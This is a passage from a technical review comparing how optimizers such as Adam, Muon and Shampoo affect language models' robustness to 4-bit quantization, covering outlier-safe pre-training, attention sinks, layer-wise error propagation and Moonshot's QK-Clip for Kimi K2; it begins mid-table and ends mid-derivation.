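| MMLU | 25 | 39.5 | 25.4 | 38.5 | 31.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 41.0 | 26.0 | 40.4 | 34.0 |
| PIQA | 50 | 76.1 | 49.0 | 75.5 | 65.6 |
| SIQA | 33 | 43.6 | 37.2 | 44.4 | 41.3 |
| TriviaQA | 0 | 23.9 | 0.0 | 22.4 | 7.8 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 56.6 | 49.9 | 55.8 | 49.8 |
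| Average | 25.3 | 45.9 | 26.5 | 44.4 | 35.7 |

Rounding to 4 bits cut the Adam model's average from 45.9 to 26.5, and guessing alone would score 25.3. The model was close to chance on every benchmark, so it had lost nearly all its ability. The OSP model kept just over half of its margin above chance, but it too fell to chance on WinoGrande, solved almost none of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, and lost about two-thirds of its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall.

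Twelve open models of similar size, all trained with Adam, did about as badly as the Adam model after 4-bit quantization, averaging between 26.2 and 29.3. The best of them, Qwen 2, stayed clearly above chance on only a few benchmarks. A high score before quantization gave no protection, as SmolLM 2 had the second-highest average beforehand, 49.7, and the lowest afterwards. The OSP model's 4-bit average of 35.7 nearly matched the unquantized average of TinyLlama (35.8), the weakest of the twelve. These models differ from the OSP model in their data, architecture and length of training, so the Adam model trained alongside it is the fairer comparison.

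The longer run improved the OSP model before quantization but made it worse after quantization. Between 100 billion and one trillion tokens, its unquantized average rose from 41.4 to 44.4. With weights, activations and key-value cache all at 4 bits, its average fell from 37.5 to 35.7, and its perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 19.6 to 45.9. Park and colleagues do not discuss this decline. Kurtosis stayed low during it, so low kurtosis does not guarantee that a model will stay easy to quantize as training continues.

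In the ablation, the unquantized Adam and OSP models averaged 41.5 and 41.4. After a trillion tokens, the unquantized Adam model led by 1.5 points and scored higher on nine of the ten benchmarks. Park and colleagues describe the OSP model's scores as comparable to those of the open models but do not comment on this gap. Each model was trained only once, so it is hard to know how much of the gap is due to chance.

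Weak weight decay may have caused both problems. Liu and colleagues found that Muon initially learned faster without weight decay, but that some weights then grew too large. Park and colleagues set weight decay to 0.01 for both models, but the usual implementation multiplies this by the learning rate, which was ten times lower for Muon. If they used that implementation, weight decay alone would shrink a weight to about a third of its initial size over the whole OSP run, compared with about 0.001% under Adam. A run with stronger weight decay could test this explanation.

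### What better quantization methods recover

Better quantization methods than RTN close most of the gap. Park and colleagues measured perplexity on WikiText-2 after applying several of them to both trillion-token models:

| Quantization method | Adam | OSP |
|---|---|---|
| RTN | 14,475.51 | 45.92 |
| RTN with Hadamard rotation of feed-forward hidden channels | 4,794.00 | 19.27 |
| GPTQ with the same rotation | 3,723.46 | 14.29 |
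| QuaRot | 16.62 | 14.38 |
| SpinQuant | 14.94 | 13.66 |

GPTQ rounds the weights gradually and adjusts those it has not yet rounded to compensate for the errors. It improves only the weights, so it cannot fix a model whose activations round badly. QuaRot rotates the residual stream as well as the feed-forward hidden channels, and SpinQuant learns its rotations from data instead of fixing them. According to the code repository of Park's group, dmis-lab's *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025), the GPTQ test included the feed-forward rotation and the QuaRot test rotated all the weights.

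The comparison between GPTQ and QuaRot is the most informative. The group's software uses GPTQ for the weights in both cases, so QuaRot's main addition is the rotation of the residual stream. This lowered the Adam model's perplexity from 3,723 to 16.6 but barely changed the OSP model's, which went from 14.3 to 14.4. Rotation should help the Adam model a great deal if its large values line up with the stream's channels, and it should make little difference to the OSP model if that model's stream has no special directions. The results match both predictions and are better evidence for the symmetry argument than kurtosis, because they measure the damage from rounding directly.

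The practical value of OSP depends on which rotations are available when the model runs. Without any, the OSP model is far ahead of the Adam model, although its perplexity of 45.9 is still poor. With only the feed-forward rotation, the OSP model works reasonably well, while the Adam model remains useless. With a full set of rotations, OSP's advantage is small. The Adam model's perplexity was 16% higher than the OSP model's with QuaRot and 9% higher with SpinQuant.

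The full set of rotations may also take little more computation than the feed-forward rotation alone. Developers can multiply a rotation of the residual stream into the weights before deployment, so it adds no computation when the model runs. The feed-forward rotation has to run on every forward pass because a nonlinear function comes just before it. OSP removes the need for the residual-stream rotation, but the model still benefits greatly from the feed-forward one.

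Park and colleagues report quantized benchmark scores for the two trillion-token models only with RTN, not with QuaRot or SpinQuant. The Adam model scored 1.5 points higher before quantization, so the two might score about equally after either of those methods.

### Attention sinks without massive activations

Bondarenko and colleagues proposed in 2023 that attention sinks cause massive activations. On their account, a sink head gives the other tokens almost no weight by pushing their scores far below zero, which requires very large activations. If so, a model without massive activations should have no sinks.

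Park and colleagues searched both models for activations more than six standard deviations from the mean. They found such outliers at delimiters and similar tokens in the Adam model and reported none in the OSP model. But many of the OSP model's attention heads still concentrated on the first token.

Their explanation begins with the softmax, the function that turns a head's scores $s_j$ into attention weights. Adding the same constant $c$ to every score changes nothing:

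$$\frac{e^{s_j+c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k+c}} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. If a head gives 99% of its attention to the first of 1,000 tokens and divides the rest equally, the first token's score must be 11.5 higher than the others. The head can score the first token 0 and the others −11.5, or it can use 5.75 and −5.75. Both options produce the same attention weights, but the second keeps every score within 5.75 of zero.

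Park and colleagues found that the scores in the Adam model's sink heads were mostly negative, while those in the OSP model were more balanced around zero. The Adam model's sink heads also relied on a few large channels in the query and key vectors, while the OSP model's used many channels. Both patterns can produce the same score, which is the dot product of a query and a key divided by the square root of the number of channels in the head. With 64 channels, a score of 11.5 needs a dot product of 92, which can come from a single channel with the value 9.6 in both vectors or from all 64 channels with values of about 1.2.

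This explains how a sink can exist without outlier channels, and Park and colleagues conclude that sinks do not inherently cause massive activations. They call the analysis preliminary. They do not report how many sink heads each model had, and they did not test the effect of changing the scores or activations. The two models differ in normalization and embeddings as well as optimizer, so the change in the scores may not be due to Muon alone.

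Other experiments also separate the two phenomena. McClendon and colleagues cite V-scale, a modification that weakens the gradients flowing back through attention's value vectors. It suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place. Kaul and colleagues found that softmax-1 nearly eliminated the sink but not the outlier channels.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) instead proposes that massive activations cause sinks. In the models it examines, the first token's vector suddenly grows at one layer and becomes nearly the same for every input, and sinks appear in the layers after it. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports similar timing. Massive activations appeared two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama. However, it concludes from intervention experiments that the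 direction of causation depends on the architecture.

The OSP model shows that a sink does not need a few enormous channels in the residual stream. A sink could still depend on a long, nearly constant vector at the first token, because such a vector could be spread over all the channels. Measuring the length of the first token's vector in the OSP model would help to test this.

### Stated limits and the released models

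Park and colleagues tested only one model size and plan to try 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, which are common sizes for models that run on phones. They also did not compare Muon extensively with Shampoo or SOAP, because preparing a training program for their hardware often took more than an hour. They appear to have trained at least one Shampoo model, since their public collection includes dmis-lab's *OSP-1.4B-100B-Shampoo-SSNorm*, whose name indicates training with Shampoo and SSNorm on 100 billion tokens. The paper gives no quantization results for it, but anyone could download it and compare it with the corresponding Muon model.

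The group also released the trillion-token models and all six ablation models. No one appears to have published an interpretability study of them, although they are well suited to one. If the OSP model's residual stream has no outlier channels, one or two coordinates should no longer dominate the cosine similarities between its vectors. But its channels might not be any easier to interpret, because removing the special axes removes any reason for a concept to line up with a single channel.

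The closest available work, *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), compares the hidden activations of GPT-2 Medium models trained with Muon and Adam. Activations under Muon were spread over more directions, and the ten strongest directions held a smaller share of the total energy, though still about 73%. These measures do not change when the axes rotate, so they cannot show whether the strongest directions line up with individual channels.

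## Six optimizers compared under 4-bit quantization

The trillion-token comparison changed both the architecture and the optimizer, so it cannot show how much the optimizer contributed. *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis et al., ICLR 2026) kept one architecture and changed only the optimizer. It found that models with smaller outliers were not always easier to quantize. Muon's models had the smallest outliers, yet at 1.5 billion parameters, 4-bit rounding harmed Muon's model far more than AdamW's. Shampoo's models had the largest outliers but degraded least.

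### One architecture, six optimizers

The study compares AdamW, Muon, Shampoo, SOAP, PSGD (2015) and Scion (2025). PSGD multiplies the gradient by a matrix on each side, as Shampoo does, but fits those matrices differently. Scion orthogonalizes its updates, as Muon does.

All the models use the architecture of OLMo 2, a family of open language models. It includes QK-Norm, which normalizes queries and keys and is also part of the Outlier Protected block. It also normalizes the output of each attention and feed-forward layer before adding it to the residual stream, whereas LLaMA models normalize each layer's input. Vlassis and colleagues modified the architecture by using one matrix for both the input and output embeddings and by using ReLU² in the feed-forward layers. ReLU² sets negative values to zero and squares positive ones.

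They trained models of six sizes, from 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. The largest was trained on 30 billion tokens, a small fraction of the trillion that Park and colleagues used for a model of similar size. They tuned each optimizer's settings other than the learning rate on the 50-million-parameter model, then tried eight learning rates at each larger size except the largest. At 1.5 billion parameters, they trained only AdamW, Muon and Shampoo, with five learning rates centred on the best one from the next smaller size.

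Vlassis et al. compared checkpoints that had the same validation loss before quantization, so that no optimizer benefited from having trained a better model to begin with. At each model size they used the lowest loss that every optimizer could reach, which was 2.75 at 760 million parameters and 2.57 at 1.5 billion. The unquantized accuracies in the paper come from each optimizer's best checkpoint instead, so subtracting the quantized scores from them would give a misleading measure of the accuracy lost to quantization.

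The comparison used plain round-to-nearest quantization at W4A4, without rotation, on the weights and inputs of all linear layers. Each row had its own scale, which for activations means one scale per token.

### Accuracy after rounding

The table gives average accuracy after rounding on three multiple-choice benchmarks, PIQA, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. Guessing would score about 33.

| Parameters | AdamW | Muon | Shampoo | SOAP | PSGD | Scion |
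|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50M | 40.23 | 41.88 | 40.84 | 43.36 | 42.69 | 42.44 |
| 125M | 45.15 | 45.23 | 45.68 | 46.35 | 47.39 | 46.04 |
| 350M | 49.23 | 47.42 | 53.93 | 49.08 | 50.09 | 49.80 |
| 500M | 55.17 | 50.60 | 55.65 | 50.91 | 54.01 | 52.14 |
| 760M | 59.22 | 50.00 | 59.26 | 46.22 | 52.11 | 53.74 |
| 1.5B | 62.51 | 47.75 | 63.88 | not trained | not trained | not trained |

The ranking depends on model size. At 50 and 125 million parameters, AdamW came last and SOAP beat it by one to three points, which agrees with He and colleagues' finding for SOAP at that scale. The order changed from 350 million parameters upwards. AdamW and Shampoo kept improving as the models grew, while Muon stopped improving at 500 million and SOAP dropped sharply at 760 million.

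Test loss after rounding shows the same crossover between Muon and AdamW. At 125 million parameters, Muon's loss was slightly lower (4.15 against 4.23). At 1.5 billion, it was much higher (9.73 against 3.77), which corresponds to a perplexity of about 17,000 for Muon and 43 for AdamW. Muon's accuracy worsened less than its perplexity, probably because a multiple-choice score depends only on which answer the model ranks highest.

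Shampoo's lead over AdamW is much less certain than Muon's collapse. Two models with nearly the same loss can differ by a point or two in accuracy. At 760 million parameters, the best unquantized SOAP and AdamW models differed by only 0.01 in test loss but by 1.6 points in accuracy. Shampoo's lead was only 0.04 points at that size. Its 1.4-point lead at 1.5 billion parameters could come from the same kind of difference, but Muon's deficit of about 15 points is too large for that explanation.

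Matching checkpoints on loss means comparing them at different stages of training. Muon ended with the lowest loss at 1.5 billion parameters, so it presumably reached the matched loss earlier in its run than AdamW did, perhaps while its learning rate was still higher. These differences could affect how well the checkpoints withstand quantization. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2026) studied the training runs of open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In their own controlled experiments, they found that the learning rate determines how well a model withstands rounding when all other settings are fixed, and that averaging several checkpoints makes it more robust.

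Timing does not explain SOAP's result, though. SOAP's final loss at 760 million parameters was slightly worse than AdamW's, so its checkpoint probably came from at least as late in training, yet it scored 13 points lower. The learning rates could still be a cause, since each optimizer used the rate that gave it the lowest loss.

### Why the outlier measures missed it

In the 760-million-parameter models, MMR near the end of the network was about 60 to 105 for Muon and about 80 to 160 for Scion across the learning rates tested. It reached the thousands for the other four optimizers. Raising the learning rate raised MMR under every optimizer.

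The high values for Shampoo and SOAP conflict with the symmetry argument, which implies that neither should favour individual channels. The architecture may be partly responsible. In OLMo 2, the learned gains multiply each layer's output just before it enters the residual stream, so a channel with a large gain receives larger values from that layer at every token. He and colleagues had removed the gains in the experiment where SOAP and the rotated AdaFactor lowered kurtosis. The gains cannot be the whole explanation, because Muon's MMR stayed low in the same architecture.

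Vlassis and colleagues then plotted the accuracy of the six quantized 760-million-parameter models against MMR and kurtosis, both measured at the output of the last block. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.62 with MMR and 0.70 with kurtosis. They describe this as little or no correlation, but both values are fairly large and in the opposite direction from the one expected, since models with larger outliers tended to be more accurate after rounding. With only six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level. The data therefore do not establish that outliers help, but they also do not support using either measure to choose an optimizer.

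One reason for the failure may be that even Muon's max-median ratio (MMR) is too high for 4-bit rounding. With levels from −7 to 7, any value below one-fourteenth of the largest in its row rounds to zero, so a token with an MMR above 14 loses more than half of its values. If a typical token in Muon's model has an MMR near the average of 60 to 105, most of its channels would already round to zero, and an MMR of 1,000 could do little further damage to those activations.

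Another weakness is that the study measures outliers at the output of the last block. That output feeds only the matrix that produces the token scores, after a final normalization whose gains can shrink a large channel, as Qiu and colleagues found. The 17 blocks of the 760-million-parameter model contain about 100 other weight matrices, and the quantizer rounds the input to each separately. An outlier at the output of the last block may be a poor guide to outliers in those inputs.

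### Splitting the error

Vlassis and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how rounding errors pass from layer to layer. They treat the network as a chain of modules, where module $\ell$ turns its input $h_{\ell-1}$ into $h_\ell = f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$. A module can be a linear layer, a normalization, an activation function or the addition of a layer's output to the residual stream. After quantization, the module computes a slightly different function $f_\ell^q$ on an input $h_{\ell-1}^q$ that already contains errors. Both changes contribute to the output error $\Delta h_\ell = h_\ell^q - h_\ell$, which they write as $\Delta h_\ell = a_\ell + b_\ell$.

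The inherited part $a_\ell$ is the effect of changing the input while holding the function fixed:

$$a_\ell = \tfrac12\Big[\big(f_\ell^q(h_{\ell-1}^q) - f_\ell^q(h_{\ell-1})\big) + \big(f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}^q) - f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big)\Big].$$

The new part $b_\ell$ is the effect of changing the function while holding the input fixed:

$$b_\ell = \tfrac12\Big[\big(f_\ell^q(h_{\ell-1}^q) - f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}^q)\big) + \big(f_\ell^q(h_{\ell-1}) - f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big)\Big].$$

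Changing the input before the function gives a slightly different answer from changing the function first. Each part is therefore an average over the two orders, which treats both causes alike, and the parts still add up exactly to $\Delta h_\ell$.

Dividing by the size of the unquantized output and squaring gives the relative error $R_\ell$:

$$R_\ell = \frac{\lVert \Delta h_\ell\rVert^2}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert^2} = \underbrace{\frac{\lVert a_\ell\rVert^2}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert^2}}_{A_\ell} + \underbrace{\frac{\lVert b_\ell\rVert^2}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert^2}}_{B_\ell} + \underbrace{\frac{2\langle a_\ell, b_\ell\rangle}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert^2}}_{C_\ell}.$$

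$A_\ell$ is the inherited error, $B_\ell$ is the new error, and $C_\ell$ is their interaction. $C_\ell$ is positive if the two errors point in similar directions and negative if they partly cancel.

Suppose a module multiplies its input by 2, and rounding its weight changes the factor to 2.1. The correct input is 10, but errors from earlier modules have changed it to 12. The correct output is 20 and the quantized output is 25.2, an error of 5.2. Changing the input adds 4.2 with the rounded weight and 4 with the exact one, so the average is $a = 4.1$. Changing the weight adds 1.2 with the wrong input and 1 with the correct one, so the average is $b = 1.1$. The relative error is $R = (5.2/20)^2 = 0.0676$, the sum of $A = 0.0420$, $B = 0.0030$ and the interaction $C = 0.0226$. The interaction is large here because the two errors are single numbers, which can only have the same sign or opposite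 signs. In a vector with thousands of channels, two unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so $C$ is close to zero.

$R_L$, the relative error at the final module $L$, ranks the six 760-million-parameter models in the same order as their accuracy after rounding. It excludes the largest 1% of values.

| Optimizer | $R_L$ | Length of the error relative to the signal | Accuracy at W4A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
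| Shampoo | 0.168 | 41% | 59.26 |
| AdamW | 0.230 | 48% | 59.22 |
| Scion | 0.265 | 51% | 53.74 |
| PSGD | 0.299 | 55% | 52.11 |
| Muon | 0.569 | 75% | 50.00 |
| SOAP | 0.911 | 95% | 46.22 |

The correlation is −0.89, which is significant even with only six models. But computing $R_L$ requires quantizing the model and comparing its final activations with the originals, and at that point one could run the benchmarks on the quantized model instead. $R_L$ is mainly useful because the same quantity can be tracked through the network to find where quantization error builds up.

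### How errors grow with depth

In nearly every module of every model, $A_\ell$ made up most of the error, while $B_\ell$ and $C_\ell$ were small. What mattered was how strongly each module amplified the error it received. Vlassis and colleagues call this the gain:

$$G_\ell = \frac{A_\ell}{R_{\ell-1}}.$$

If the interaction is negligible, the error is $R_\ell = G_\ell R_{\ell-1} + B_\ell$. Suppose two networks both start with no error. In the first, large outliers make each layer add a new error $B_\ell$ of 0.004, but each layer also shrinks the inherited error by 5%, a gain $G_\ell$ of 0.95. In the second, each layer adds only 0.001 but has a gain of 1.1.

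| Layers | $R$ with new error 0.004 and gain 0.95 | $R$ with new error 0.001 and gain 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| 20 | 0.051 | 0.057 |
| 30 | 0.063 | 0.164 |

The second network rounds each layer four times as accurately, but its error after 30 layers is more than twice as large. Of the total error at the last layer, 0.163 comes from earlier layers and only 0.001 is added there. Measuring outliers in any single layer would have ranked the two networks in the wrong order. The example is also consistent with Muon and SOAP falling behind as the models grew, since the larger models mostly had more blocks (4 at 50 million parameters and 25 at 1.5 billion).

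For a linear layer with weight matrix $W$, the gain splits into two factors. Let $\varepsilon$ be the rounding error in the weights, and let $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ be the spectral norm (the greatest possible stretch). Then

$$G_\ell = \underbrace{\left(\frac{\lVert W + \tfrac12\varepsilon\rVert_*}{\lVert W\rVert_*}\right)^2}_{\text{spectral ratio}} \times \underbrace{\left(\frac{\cos\phi}{\cos\psi}\right)^2}_{\text{alignment ratio}}.$$

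The spectral ratio compares the matrix's greatest stretch before and after the weights change. In the alignment ratio, $\cos\psi$ is the stretch of the correct input divided by the greatest possible stretch, and $\cos\phi$ is the same fraction for the incoming error. The gain is therefore high if the matrix stretches the error more than it stretches the correct input.

For example, suppose a matrix stretches one direction by 4 and a perpendicular direction by 1, and rounding does not change the matrix. A signal of length 10 lies along the weak direction, and an error of length 1 lies along the strong one. After multiplication, the signal still has length 10 but the error has length 4, so the relative error rises from 10% to 40%. Here $\cos\phi = 1$ and $\cos\psi = 0.25$, which gives a gain of 16. If the signal and error swapped directions, the gain would be 1/16.

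In the 760-million-parameter models, the spectral ratio was close to 1 under every optimizer, so almost all the differences in gain came from alignment. Muon had the highest gain in the linear layers, and AdamW and Shampoo had the lowest. Incoming errors were least aligned with the weights' strongest directions under AdamW, and were less aligned under Shampoo than under most other optimizers. In the other modules, gains were similar for every optimizer except Shampoo, whose gain had two upward spikes and one sharp drop. Vlassis and colleagues say only that Muon's high gain may explain its losses.

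Muon's even updates could explain this gain. If they lead to weight matrices with roughly equal singular values, those matrices stretch error and signal by similar amounts, and the gain is about 1. A matrix with a few dominant directions can suppress error relative to the signal if the signal lies along them. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix might have one singular value of 10 and 999 of 1. A signal with half its squared length along the strong direction then grows 50.5-fold in squared length, while an error in a random direction typically grows only 1.1-fold, so the gain is about 0.02. If this explanation is right, the evenness that keeps any one direction from growing too large also stops the matrices from suppressing rounding errors.

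This explanation is speculative and leaves much unexplained. Equal singular values can raise the gain to at most 1, but some of the measured gains were well above 1. It also doesn't explain why Shampoo and SOAP, which use the same matrices $L$ and $R$, had the smallest and largest final errors.

### What the decomposition does not rule out

The small share of new error does not mean that outliers are harmless. Applying the rule for $R_\ell$ repeatedly gives

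$$R_L = \sum_{k=1}^{L} B_k \prod_{j=k+1}^{L} G_j,$$

so all the inherited error began as new error in some earlier module. If a change to training halved every $B_k$ and left the gains alone, the final error would halve as well. In the second network of the example, new error supplies less than 1% of the last layer's total, but halving it everywhere would still cut the final error from 0.164 to 0.082. Outliers could therefore do serious damage early in the network and appear at the end only as inherited error. The explanation based on gain requires the optimizers to differ more in their gains than in the new error they cause.

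The feed-forward hidden channels are a likely place for such damage. In the ablation by Park and colleagues, rotating these channels rescued the model trained with Muon alone. ReLU² probably makes their values harder to round, because it squares the ratio between large and small values. If the largest value in a row is 4 times a typical one, the 4-bit step is 0.57 times the typical value, and the typical value is rounded with an error of about 14%. After squaring, the largest value is 16 times the typical one, the step is 2.3 times the typical value, and the typical value rounds to zero. All six optimizers were tested with ReLU², so it cannot by itself explain their different scores, but it could magnify existing differences.

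Rotating the hidden channels of the same checkpoints before rounding could separate these explanations. If Muon's accuracy recovered, large values in those channels would be the main problem. Vlassis and colleagues plan to study other quantization methods.

### Training with 4-bit rounding

Most of the gap disappears when the model trains with rounding from the start. Vlassis and colleagues tested this with QuEST, a method for quantization-aware training. In every linear layer, QuEST applies a Hadamard transform to the inputs and weights, clips them at the limit that minimizes the squared rounding error, and rounds them to 4 bits. The backward pass ignores gradients for values far outside the limit.

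The 16-bit and 4-bit models in the next table all come from full training runs, so subtracting their scores is valid here. The paper reports most of its differences as percentages of the 16-bit score, but its figure for Muon at 1.5 billion parameters, −2.11, is in points, which makes Muon's loss look smaller beside the others than it was. The differences below are all in points.

| Optimizer | 760M, 16-bit | 760M, 4-bit | Difference | 1.5B, 16-bit | 1.5B, 4-bit | Difference |
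|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 63.90 | 62.22 | −1.68 | 67.93 | 66.82 | −1.11 |
| Muon | 64.63 | 62.32 | −2.31 | 69.19 | 67.08 | −2.11 |
| PSGD | 61.47 | 60.50 | −0.97 | not trained | not trained | |
| Scion | 63.82 | 62.30 | −1.52 | not trained | not trained | |
| Shampoo | 63.05 | 62.76 | −0.29 | 68.16 | 67.34 | −0.82 |
| SOAP | 62.27 | 61.79 | −0.48 | not trained | not trained | |

At 1.5 billion parameters, the three 4-bit models score within 0.52 points of each other, compared with 16 points after round-to-nearest. Muon still loses the most accuracy, but it starts from the highest score and finishes slightly ahead of AdamW. SOAP, which did worst under round-to-nearest at 760 million parameters, loses less than half a point.

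QuEST differs from round-to-nearest in two ways that could help Muon and SOAP. Training lets the weights adapt to the rounding, and the Hadamard transform spreads out large values before rounding. The experiment changes both at once, so it cannot show which one closed the gap.

Shampoo lost the least accuracy at the three largest model sizes. The paper's claim that it did so for "almost all of the model sizes" is too strong, since AdamW lost less at 50 and 125 million parameters and SOAP lost slightly less at 350 million.

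To estimate how these results might extend to larger models, they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts test loss $L$ from the number of parameters $N$:

$$L = \frac{A'}{(N\rho)^{\alpha}} + E.$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model, and $A'$ and $\alpha$ determine how quickly the loss approaches it. The parameter efficiency $\rho$ is 1 for 16-bit training by definition. For 4-bit training, it is the size of the 16-bit model that would perform equally well, as a fraction of the 4-bit model's size. Shampoo's value was 0.879, so a 4-bit Shampoo model with 1.5 billion parameters should match a 16-bit one with about 1.3 billion. The other values were 0.863 for AdamW, 0.856 for Scion, 0.852 for Muon, 0.822 for SOAP and 0.739 for PSGD.

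Shampoo may not really be first, because the uncertainty in its efficiency, ±0.018, is larger than its lead over AdamW, and each curve is fitted to only five or six model sizes. Vlassis and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by leaving out one size at a time, but always kept the largest model because the fit became unstable without it. The efficiency also compares each optimizer only with its own 16-bit results. A high value means that 4-bit training does little harm, but an optimizer with a lower value can still produce the better 4-bit model.

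The choice of optimizer depends on how developers will run the model. Xu argues that an optimizer with a slightly worse 16-bit loss may be preferable if its models are much easier to quantize. At 1.5 billion parameters, Muon was the best of the three for 16-bit use but by far the worst for plain 4-bit rounding. With quantization-aware training, the choice hardly mattered.

### Follow-up work and a withdrawn result

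No one appears to have published an independent replication of the six-optimizer comparison. Related work from 2026, done under easier conditions, mostly finds small differences between Muon and AdamW.

*Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) tested 4-bit weight rounding on two small models, nanoGPT and Pythia-70M, with three training seeds for each. On Pythia-70M, rounding raised perplexity by nearly the same amount for Muon (10.96%) and AdamW (11.12%). Methods based on plain gradient descent did worst. The paper's method adds small perturbations to the weights during training to make the model less sensitive to such changes. This reduced Muon's increase to 10.20%, and a similar method reduced AdamW's to about 10.4%, so the perturbations mattered more than the choice between Muon and AdamW. These results do not contradict Muon's collapse at 1.5 billion parameters, because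 the models here were far smaller and only their weights were rounded, while the collapse occurred with both weights and activations at 4 bits.

*Bit-by-Bit*, which found no clear benefit from Muon in quantization-aware training, suggests another possible reason for that result. It constantly recomputed its rounding scales as the weights changed, which may have weakened the benefit of Muon's updates. A theoretical analysis by Tang et al. (2026), *A Convergence Analysis of Adaptive Optimizers Under Floating-Point Quantization*, found that Muon tolerates low-precision arithmetic during training better than Adam does. Adam is especially sensitive to errors in its stored averages of squared gradients, which Muon does not keep. That analysis concerns whether training converges, and a model that trains well in low precision may still have activations that are hard to round.

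*Advancing Model Refinement*, described earlier as a comparison of Adam and Muon for distillation, no longer counts as evidence of Muon's robustness. According to its correction notice, both groups of models used AdamW because the training software silently replaced the chosen optimizer with its default. The notice warns readers not to rely on the findings about Muon, and a corrected study is in preparation.

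The original version reported that Muon-trained models lost less accuracy under 4-bit GPTQ on six of eight benchmarks. It also reported lower activation kurtosis for Muon on four benchmarks (MMLU, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SIQA). GPTQ rounded the weights but left the activations in 16 bits, so activation outliers could have affected the accuracy loss only indirectly.

The mistake does provide a measure of chance variation. Two groups of models trained with the same optimizer but tuned separately differed in kurtosis by up to 2.6 on a base of about 150, and one group seemed more robust on three-quarters of the benchmarks. According to the correction notice, repeated GPTQ runs on a single model can also differ by several points. Small differences between optimizers, such as Shampoo's lead over AdamW, are therefore weak evidence without repeated runs.

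## Limits on weights and attention scores in Muon training

The outlier comparisons described so far cover models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. In much larger models trained with Muon, developers have seen another kind of extreme value, attention scores that keep growing during training. Muon limits the size of each update but not the total of many updates, so some developers have added explicit limits on the scores or on the weights that produce them.

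### Attention scores in Kimi K2

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model, in July 2025. Such a model sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward networks, so Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens with MuonClip, which combines Muon, weight decay and a new step called QK-Clip.

The model's technical report, *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), justifies QK-Clip with a smaller run. Moonshot trained a 53-billion-parameter model with Muon but without it, and the highest attention score passed 1,000 within 15,000 steps. Scores that high usually made training unstable, with spikes in the loss and occasional divergence. They are also far higher than necessary, since a gap of 11.5 between scores was enough to produce the attention sink in the earlier example.

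Smaller models had shown little sign of this problem. Jianlin Su (苏剑林, 2025), one of the method's developers, reports in the blog post *QK-Clip* that the highest attention score in Moonlight, Moonshot's earlier 16-billion-parameter model, peaked at 120 and then fell without intervention.

Su describes several failed attempts to limit attention scores. Stronger weight decay made the model worse, and lower learning rates for the query and key weights did not help. Capping the scores just before the softmax only hid the problem, because the uncapped scores kept growing. QK-Norm, which normalizes queries and keys, controls the scores but cannot be used with the multi-head latent attention (MLA) in Kimi K2. MLA saves memory by storing a compressed vector for each token, and the software never reconstructs the full keys during text generation, so it cannot normalize them. Normalizing only the available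 parts kept the scores down but badly hurt performance on long texts.

### How QK-Clip works

QK-Clip uses the scores themselves to decide when to shrink the weights. Each training step goes as follows:

1. During the forward pass, record the highest score $S^h$ that each attention head $h$ produces anywhere in the batch.
2. Update the weights with Muon and weight decay as usual.
3. For each head whose $S^h$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, compute $\gamma = \tau / S^h$. Kimi K2 used $\tau = 100$.
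4. Multiply that head's query weights by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ and its key weights by $\sqrt{\gamma}$.

A score is a product of a query and a key, so it is multiplied by $\gamma$. If a head's highest score is 400, then $\gamma$ is 0.25, the query and key weights both halve, and the score falls to about 100. It may not be exactly 100 because the Muon update in step 2 has also changed the weights since the measurement.

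In MLA, all heads share the part of each key that carries the token's position. Shrinking that part would disturb heads whose scores are normal, so QK-Clip leaves it unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query weights by the full $\gamma$ in the head being clipped. An early version of QK-Clip rescaled every head in a layer whenever one head's scores exceeded the threshold. Moonshot switched to scaling heads separately after finding that only a few heads per layer had growing scores.

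In Kimi K2, the first heads reached the attention score threshold of 100 at about step 7,000 of 220,000. For about the next 60,000 steps, Muon's updates kept raising the scores and QK-Clip kept reducing them. During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the heads, or about 500 of 3,904, needed clipping at least once. After that, the scores in every head stayed below 100 without clipping. The training loss had no spikes.

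Su suggests that weight decay eventually brings the scores down by itself, provided training does not fail early on. Moonshot did not report a Kimi K2 run without QK-Clip, so the scores above 1,000 and those held at 100 come from different models. Clipping appears to do no harm, since even a threshold of 30 barely changed the loss in a 3-billion-parameter model.

*Motif 3* (2026), another technical report on a model trained with Muon, describes using QK-Clip for the same reason. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) describes a less direct limit, which removes the part of each Muon update that would make a monitored eigenvalue grow too fast. This gave weaker control, and the highest score in one attention head still rose from 209 to 1,144 in 10,000 steps.

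QK-Clip does not remove outlier channels. In ordinary attention, it scales all channels of a head's queries by the same factor, and does the same for the keys, so the largest channel stays just as large relative to the others. It changes the residual stream only through its later effects on training.

### Why Muon might raise the scores

Before division by the square root of the head's width, a score cannot exceed the product of four quantities:

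$$|q_i \cdot k_j| \;\le\; \lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert\,\lVert W_q\rVert_*\,\lVert W_k\rVert_*.$$

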